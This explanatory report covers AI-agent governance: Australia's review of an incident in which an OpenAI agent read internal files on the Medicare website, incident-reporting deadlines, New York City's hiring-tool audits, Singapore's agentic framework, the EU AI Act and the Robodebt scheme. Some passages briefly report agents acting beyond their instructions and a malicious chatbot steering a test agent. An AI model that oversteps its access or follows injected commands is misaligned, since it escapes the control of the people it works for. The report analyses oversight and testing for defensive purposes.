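PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate" but its cooperation since then constructive. It also criticises the government, which had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks but none designed for a novel incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early on, which helps explain why technical staff had the case for days before it reached the prime minister's office. The review recommends faster information sharing between the technical agencies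 and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, which OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. The recommendations don't themselves create a duty to report or set a start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). Albanese plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

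Two other recommendations could work against each other. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes proposals to explore legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A developer that fears prosecution has a reason to wait for its lawyers before telling anyone about an incident, so any protection has to be strong enough to outweigh that. The Guardian reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident.

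### What the reporting deadlines cover

Laws elsewhere already set reporting deadlines, but they differ in whom they bind and who receives the reports. The table below covers the GDPR and two American laws, whose main terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Whom it binds | Time limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most heavily trained AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State authorities |
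| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue over $500 million | 72 hours | State authorities |
| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | 72 hours for a breach of that data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |

If these limits had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's limit and by 27 August under California's, which is still two weeks before the email. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because the time runs from when the developer learns of an incident, and a developer that doesn't look through its logs may not learn of one.

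The Medicare incident might not have qualified anyway. Both American laws cover "critical safety incidents". California's definition centres on death or injury, catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their own developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that reads internal files on a statistics website probably falls outside it. Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI could have fully complied with California's law by reporting it to the state, without telling Services Australia.

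Neither American law covers a company that only uses somebody else's agent, though the GDPR applies if the agent exposes personal data. The company can partly fill the gap with contracts, for example by requiring its suppliers to call a named person within 24 hours of suspecting that an agent has acted outside its instructions. That won't help if the company has no contract with the agent's owner, as was the case for Services Australia. Its best protection in that case is a published security contact that reaches someone on duty at any hour.

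## New York City's hiring law: auditing tools that employers classify themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools and publish the results. The audits are meant to identify bias earlier than incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software.

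### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), this includes screening as well as the final choice, but not searching for people who haven't applied.

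*The Rules of the City of New York* limit the quoted phrase, which sounds broad, to three situations. The examples come from DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

- The employer relies on the output alone, as when CV-screening software determines who gets an interview.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion, as when the software's score counts for more than the recruiters' scores.
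- The employer uses the output to overrule another conclusion, as when recruiters choose ten people to interview and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

Suppose two companies score applicants with the same program, an interviewer's rating and a written test. The first gives the program 34% of the weight and the other two 33% each, so it must have the program audited. The second gives the interviewer 34% and the program 33%, so it doesn't have to. The program has almost the same influence on applicants' scores at both companies.

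An employer that judges its tool to be only advisory does not have to audit it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the EU's highest court looked at how often lenders followed the score.

### The bias audit and the impact ratio

An independent auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 150 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8.

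Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and requires no action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

A single applicant can change a small group's ratio a lot. In a worked example from New York City's rules, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group this small out of the ratio calculation because it makes up less than 2% of the data.

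If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

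The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website, including how many applicants the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It also has to tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

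These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover it, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but can't confirm that it broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

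In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Many of the published ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28% under a milder assumption. Some audits used invented test data, including one that gave fictional applicants random scores, so its ratios don't measure how the tool treats real people.

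### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law up to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results.

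Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. So neither review could catch an employer that had wrongly classified its tool as outside the law and published nothing.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved. People who did try to complain might not have succeeded. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

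DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, seek technical help and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way of finding violations that no one has reported, so the problem of employers classifying their own tools remains.

Enforcement may still become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert, the law firm WilmerHale expects DCWP to be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The city also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

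Illinois and Connecticut take different approaches from New York City. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans AI with discriminatory effects in covered employment decisions, whether or not the employer intended them. From October 2027, Connecticut's law will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, even if that output does not outweigh every other criterion. It requires notices but not audits, although courts may consider an employer's own bias testing.

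### The employers' and vendors' side

The city's rules let an employer skip the audit if it gives its tool little weight, so the 23 employers that said the law didn't cover them may have been right. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Publishing an audit can also be risky. A ratio of 0.7 on a company's website could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, and no federal body has promised to protect employers that publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit can cost much more. Some lawyers may therefore advise against publishing, which would help explain why the 2023 audits looked so favourable.

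Employers often depend on the vendor for data as well. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, some of whom described vendors as a major obstacle. Vendors worried about exposing trade secrets and sensitive data. One auditor said it would be easy to pick the rows of data that gave excellent results, so an employer that receives a flattering audit should ask who selected the data.

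Vendors and hiring platforms told the city that its draft rules were too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the test, as industry wanted.

Another objection, in *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, was that impact ratios alone can't establish whether a tool is fair, because fairness also depends on whether its scores are valid. This criticism is reasonable, since a tool that picked applicants at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1 but be useless for hiring.

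### Mobley v. Workday

Local Law 144 makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit. A federal case in California may decide whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes personnel software, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

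In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts on their behalf. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, a judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

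Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings of 10 November in which Workday seeks to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Workday calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the great majority of the applicants who joined.

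Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. That is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs get one of those outcomes. A useful test would compare the rejection rates of similar applicants with and without the feature. Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

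If an employer says its tool is only advisory and the vendor says the employer decides, a rejected applicant may struggle to hold either responsible. Records of how the tool was used could settle part of this dispute. DCWP advises employers to record every electronic tool they use in hiring, how they used it and what other methods they used. An employer should also record which features were turned on for each job, each applicant's score, and whether the recruiter saw that score.

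### Testing an agent at work

An impact ratio is calculated from a tool's past selections or scores, so it doesn't show whether an agent can send emails without approval or whether anyone reads the applications it rejects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit that covers governance and risk assessment as well as statistics. The Comptroller recommended that DCWP also use interviews, demonstrations and system documents.

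Agents also need practical tests. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, book interviews and draft rejections that a recruiter must approve. An auditor who had no part in setting it up could run five tests.

The auditor starts by comparing the hospital's inventory with the agent's actual permissions, taken directly from the recruitment and email systems. If the inventory lists "drafts rejections" but the agent's credential also allows it to send them, the auditor records the discrepancy as a finding, even if the agent has never sent one. Where the settings are unclear, the auditor can have the agent attempt the action in a test copy of the system.

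The auditor then tests the approval step by entering a fictional applicant who doesn't qualify and checking that the agent doesn't send the rejection email until the recruiter approves it. The step fails the test if even one email goes out without approval. The test has to cover every way the agent can start, such as a recruiter's request, a new application or a nightly schedule, because the approval step may work for one and not another. It should also cover a day when the recruiter is away.

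The auditor tests whether the recruiters would notice a bad recommendation by planting 60 fictional applications among the real ones over three months. In 40 of them, the auditor replaces the agent's recommendation with a wrong one. The other 20 are unusual but have a correct recommendation, so a recruiter who overturns every recommendation doesn't get a perfect result.

| Planted case | Number | Recruiters changed the recommendation |
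|---|---|---|
| Agent confused two applicants with the same surname | 15 | 14 |
| Agent put forward a nurse with an expired licence | 10 | 9 |
| Agent rejected a nurse because it overlooked a valid licence | 15 | 3 |
| Unusual application, correct recommendation | 20 | 2 |

The recruiters in this invented example caught 26 of the 40 errors, or 65%. That is only a rough estimate of their catch rate, but the breakdown shows they rarely catch wrongful rejections. They may not be opening the full application when the agent recommends "reject". The hospital could display the licence next to each recommendation and repeat the test.

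Somebody outside the recruitment team should keep the list of planted cases, make sure that no fictional applicant takes a real applicant's interview slot, and remove the cases from the hospital's statistics afterwards.

For the fourth test, the auditor picks 30 real applicants at random from the hospital's list of applicants, because a sample drawn from the logs can't include actions that the agent never logged. A colleague then uses the logs to reconstruct what the agent read and recommended in each case, who approved the result and which settings applied. The colleague's account has to match the emails and interview bookings in the hospital's other systems.

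The last test shows whether a model update changed the agent's behaviour. The hospital keeps a fixed set of 200 past applications and runs them through the old and new versions in a test copy. It first runs the old version twice to see how much the answers vary without an update. If the two old runs disagree on six applications but the new version disagrees with the old one on 31, the update has probably changed how the agent judges people. Recruiters should then read those 31 applications to see whether the new recommendations are better and whether the changes affect one group more than others.

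Gerchick and colleagues couldn't make this comparison with the published audits, because without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between 2023 and 2024. Under the city's rules, an audit is valid for a year, so if a vendor updates its model a month after an audit, the employer can rely on the old results for another 11 months. The hospital should run the fixed set before each update goes live, and ask its supplier for enough notice to do so.

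## Singapore's guidance and the EU AI Act applied to one agent

Singapore's guidance and the EU's AI Act are both broader than New York City's law, which covers one kind of tool. The guidance covers agents of every kind. The Act covers AI across the economy, but its strictest duties apply only to certain uses. This section applies both to the invoice assistant in its threshold set-up, where it pays sums under 500 euros and escalates the rest to a clerk.

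### Singapore's framework in four parts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the guidance, and the government released the first version on 22 January 2026. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, it was the world's first framework of its kind. The guidance is voluntary. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* notes that Singapore has no law specifically on the use of AI, so companies are bound only by their other legal duties.

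Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds 15 case studies, a discussion of what can go wrong when several agents work together, and advice on reviewing changes to an agent. It also explains why limits built into software are more dependable than limits written into a prompt, and suggests ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

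The first of the four parts covers assessing and limiting risk before an agent starts work. IMDA lists factors that make a mistake more serious, such as access to sensitive data or irreversible actions. Other factors make a mistake more likely, such as a complicated task, exposure to untrusted material or a supplier that discloses little. The invoice assistant has two obvious risks, because it moves money and reads documents from outsiders.

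IMDA's main remedy is to give an agent only the tools and data it needs. The assistant would have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it, and nobody could grant it more access than they have themselves. It could pay suppliers already on file but not change their bank details.

In one case study, Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. The agent works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

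A company without special hardware can still cap total payments. A weekly ceiling of 10,000 euros on automatic payments would limit how much it could lose in a bad week. A weekly ceiling of 500 euros per supplier would also catch large bills that somebody had split into small payments.

The second part is about making people accountable. IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among the leaders who decide what agents may do, the team that builds or configures them, the security staff and the users. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. An equivalent rule for invoices would escalate a 480-euro bill from a supplier that normally charges 90 euros, even though the bill is below the 500-euro limit.

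Letting the agent make payments without approval, up to an amount the company can afford to lose, seems compatible with IMDA's framework. IMDA gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action, which, taken literally, would rule out this set-up. But it also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and doesn't object to them.

Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the riskiest actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write down a reason before approving or refusing. If no reviewer is available, the software should refuse the action by default, so an invoice for 5,000 euros would wait until the clerk returned.

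The third part covers technical controls, testing and monitoring. IMDA advises organisations to test the whole sequence of an agent's actions, and to repeat each test because an agent may behave differently the next time. Google and three Singapore government bodies, including IMDA, tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. When one agent filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open web addresses unrelated to its task.

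The company could give its assistant test invoices that contain hidden commands, duplicate numbers or the wrong currency. It could then start with a few regular suppliers and add others gradually. After launch, a small change to the instructions would need only a light review, but a new model or a higher payment limit would need a full one.

The fourth part is about users. Suppliers who deal with the assistant should know that it is an agent, what it may decide and which person to contact if it makes a mistake. The clerks need to know how it typically fails. IMDA also warns that staff can lose basic skills when agents take over routine work. Somebody still has to know how to pay the suppliers by hand if the assistant breaks down at the end of the month.

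### How Dayos sorts its IT requests

The case study from Dayos, a Singapore business automation company, shows how to decide which actions an agent may take alone. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

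| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Proposes a solution, which the employee who asked confirms; a reviewer later audits a selection |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, updates to the chart of accounts | Finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | Nothing |

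This is better than a single threshold because it considers several risk factors, including whether a review is practical. The invoice company could do the same, putting ordinary bills that match an order in the first tier, bills from new suppliers in the second, and changes to bank details in the third.

But Dayos's first tier carries more risk than the table suggests. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is the one who made the request, so an impostor who asks for a password reset will also confirm it. Dayos considers every action in this tier reversible. It can reset the password again, but the impostor will still have any data they have already copied.

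Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any tier, so the case study is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the agent handles the first tier well.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding. Its duties on human oversight and logs apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of AI in certain regulated products, such as systems that keep a machine safe. The second consists of systems whose intended purpose appears in a list called Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out its eight areas:

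- **Biometrics**, such as recognising people at a distance or reading their emotions
- **Critical infrastructure**, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity
- **Education**, such as admissions and the assessment of students
- **Employment**, such as recruitment and the management of workers
- **Essential services**, such as public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls
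- **Law enforcement**, such as judging how reliable evidence is
- **Migration and borders**, such as examining asylum and visa applications
- **Justice and democracy**, such as assisting judges or influencing elections

Only the specific uses listed within these areas are high-risk, until the Commission formally changes the list. The classification depends on a system's purpose, whatever its permissions. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore covered even if it can't send email. A coding agent that could delete a company's whole database usually wouldn't be, because ordinary software development is not on the list.

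The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

A system already on the market or in use when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Suppliers of agents may replace the underlying model several times a year, so an employer shouldn't assume that an old system will stay exempt.

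### Articles 14 and 26

The 2026 regulation left the two articles that matter most to overseers unchanged. Article 14 is about design, which is mainly the job of the provider, the body that makes the system. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
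- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 26 sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs the system generates automatically for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

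A deployer is required to keep only the logs under its control. When an agent runs on the supplier's computers, the deployer may control very few of them, so its contract should guarantee access to the logs and specify how long the supplier will keep them. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

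### The Act and the invoice assistant

Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, so neither article applies to the invoice assistant. The Act doesn't require the company to set a payment limit, keep a log or appoint somebody who can stop the assistant. That would still be true if the company removed the threshold and let the assistant pay every invoice.

Two general duties remain. The company must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that the 2026 regulation softened. If the assistant corresponds directly with people at the suppliers, its provider must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Laws on contracts, accounting and data protection still apply.

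Leaving the assistant out of the high-risk category is defensible, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that pays the wrong invoice mainly harms itself. But managers shouldn't take "not high-risk" to mean that the assistant is safe, since the label doesn't measure how much money it could lose.

The assistant could also become high-risk without gaining any new tools. For example, the company might ask it to rank freelance designers for future work by how often their invoices contained mistakes. Many Annex III uses concern natural persons, and the European Commission counts sole traders and other self-employed people as natural persons. One of its employment examples is a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for customers, which it considers high-risk because the ranking affects who gets work. The designers' ranking looks similar.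 Software that only assesses the finances of limited companies falls outside the high-risk category.

These interpretations may change. The European Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft, and they are not binding. Only the EU's highest court can settle what the Act means.

### The same agent screens job applicants

Now suppose the company connects the agent to its recruitment mailbox and has it score applicants for a warehouse job from 0 to 100. The agent rejects anyone below 40 and passes the rest to a recruiter. The set-up resembles the one for invoices, but the EU AI Act classifies this use as high-risk.

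Requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection would not change that. In the European Commission's interpretation, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot make a system "low risk" simply by adding a person. For example, the Commission considers a tool that ranks candidates high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. If that interpretation holds, an employer in the EU could not avoid the high-risk duties by giving a tool slightly less weight than another criterion, which is how an employer can avoid an audit under New York City's rules.

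Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* lists the Act's exemptions: narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, and preparatory tasks. None of them applies if the system profiles people. The Commission would exempt software that only schedules interviews, confirms receipt of applications or checks a professional licence against an official register.

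A company can't obtain these exemptions by splitting an agent into parts. If one component reads CVs, another scores them and a third books the interviews, the Commission would assess them together as long as they jointly serve the high-risk purpose. Its draft gives agents that work through linked actions as an example. A component can still qualify for an exemption if it is genuinely separate and does not influence the decision.

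The Act also relies on self-classification, because the provider decides whether an exemption applies. But the provider must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request. These records give investigators a starting point, which New York's investigators lack when an employer publishes nothing.

For the warehouse job, the company may be the provider. According to the European Commission, an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. Someone could do this in an afternoon by connecting an invoice agent to a recruitment mailbox. The company would then need technical documentation and a quality management system as well as competent recruiters.

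The company might also have to manage without the original provider's help. Under the 2026 regulation, the provider must normally share documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The company should check the product's terms before it tries the new use.

The table compares what the two approaches ask of the company and its supplier.

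| | Invoices: Singapore's advice | Invoices: AI Act | Applicants: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A person approves high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | No duty | Overseers must be able to override and stop the agent |
| Reviewers | Trained, with regular audits of their reviews | General duty to support AI literacy | Competent and trained, with authority and support |
| Logs | Record the agent's actions and protect records of failures from deletion | No duty | Keep for at least six months |
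| People affected | Tell suppliers about the agent and whom to contact | Disclose that they are dealing with AI, if it writes to them | Also tell applicants that the company uses the system to assess them |
| Serious problems | Stop the agent and escalate | No duty | Suspend use and inform the provider and authorities |

The voluntary guidance is stricter than the Act on human approval. IMDA recommends that a person approve final decisions in high-risk domains, while the Act does not require a person to approve each rejection. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps a person in charge of shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to recognise when its agents misread an unusual career. In the EU, those checkpoints would be good practice, but the product would still be in the high-risk category.

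The company also has duties before December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions that software makes alone, such as rejecting everyone below 40 without human review.

### When the human overseer is the weak point

Critics can object that both approaches depend on people, who often miss mistakes. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Article 14 requires making overseers aware of automation bias, but this may not help much, since developers who had heard of problems with agents didn't report checking the agents more carefully.

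IMDA largely accepts the objection. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and that constant approval requests cause fatigue and automation bias. It recommends relying first on limits that software enforces, then on automatic monitoring, and saving human approval for important points.

It also calls for approval requests that people can understand. Tencent's coding agent, another of the case studies, explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. When it asks to back up a database, for example, it tells the user that the original data will stay unchanged. That should help people who can't read code. But if the model that chose the command also writes the explanation, the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

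IMDA's methods for checking the reviewers are less convincing. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, but a low override rate proves little by itself. Its list of checks doesn't include planted errors, so a company that follows the framework should add them.

The EU AI Act makes human oversight only one of several requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must also manage risks, use suitable data, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and none of these requirements depends on the recruiter paying attention. The Commission is also sceptical of human reviews that are only a formality. In one of its examples, a background-check system still counts as high-risk when a person formally reviews each case but the software's risk score heavily influences who advances.

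Neither answer establishes how good the oversight has to be. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch. A regulator could argue that recruiters who catch three of 15 wrongful rejections aren't overseeing the system effectively, while the employer could reply that the recruiters were trained and had a stop button. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could use them to ask for evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

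The objection is more serious for hiring than for invoices. A programmer can write a rule that blocks every payment above 500 euros, but not one that blocks every unfair rejection. IMDA's preferred remedy, the software limit, therefore works less well for hiring, which the AI Act regulates more strictly. An employer has to find unfair rejections by other means, such as submitting test applications and having experienced colleagues re-examine a random sample of rejections.

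### Decision rights and agent identity

The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook focuses on authority and decision rights, meaning who may hand a decision to an agent and which decisions people keep. For the invoice assistant, this raises the question of whether the finance manager who chose the 500-euro limit had the authority to hand that many decisions to the agent. The clerk's reviews matter less here, because the clerk sees only the invoices that the manager's rule escalates.

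In the United States, standards work concentrates on the more technical problem of how other systems can identify an agent and verify what it is authorised to do. IMDA describes the same problem. Most login systems are designed for a single individual with fixed permissions, and they work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts other agents to help it.

A common standard could let the bank recognise that a payment request came from the assistant and that the finance department had authorised the assistant to pay up to 500 euros. The bank could then refuse a larger payment even if the company's own software had failed to stop it. However, the bank still couldn't tell whether a 480-euro invoice was genuine.

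## Robodebt: what non-technical leaders need to know and ask

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, used simple rules and no AI. It is still a useful case for anyone who supervises an AI agent, because a public inquiry documented what senior officials knew about the automated system and what they asked. The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), could compel evidence.

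The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019. A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for the law on benefits. In 2026, an OpenAI agent entered Services Australia's Medicare website.

### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, the benefit for each fortnight depended on what the person earned in that fortnight. Human Services compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and recalculated the benefit.

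Suppose a café worker works for half the year and has no income for the other half. To keep the sums simple, assume a benefit of $500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

1. She earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, $26,000 in total, and claims nothing.
2. She then loses the job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each.
3. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight.
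4. On that income, her benefit would have been only $100.
5. The software therefore finds an overpayment of $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, or $5,200. A 10% penalty brings the debt to $5,720.

She owes nothing, and the result would have been right if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to state the financial year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

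### How the department removed people from the checking

Before Robodebt, the department's staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, according to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, with hardly any staff involved.

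Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would reply online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts and notifying people.

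Later in 2017, the department put a person back into the process by adding a manual step before the software could average anyone's income, but it left the faulty averaging rule in place. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

### Warnings that reached officials

The Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's report shows that Human Services had evidence against averaging before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff had calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but with so many, someone should have asked how large they were.

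Lawyers at Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing for ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

In January 2017, an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on income averaging, but staff stopped work on the request before he got an answer. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

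Meanwhile, people were winning cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services corrected the individual cases but kept using averaging. It didn't appeal the rulings, and few outsiders knew about them because rulings at that level were unpublished. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public.

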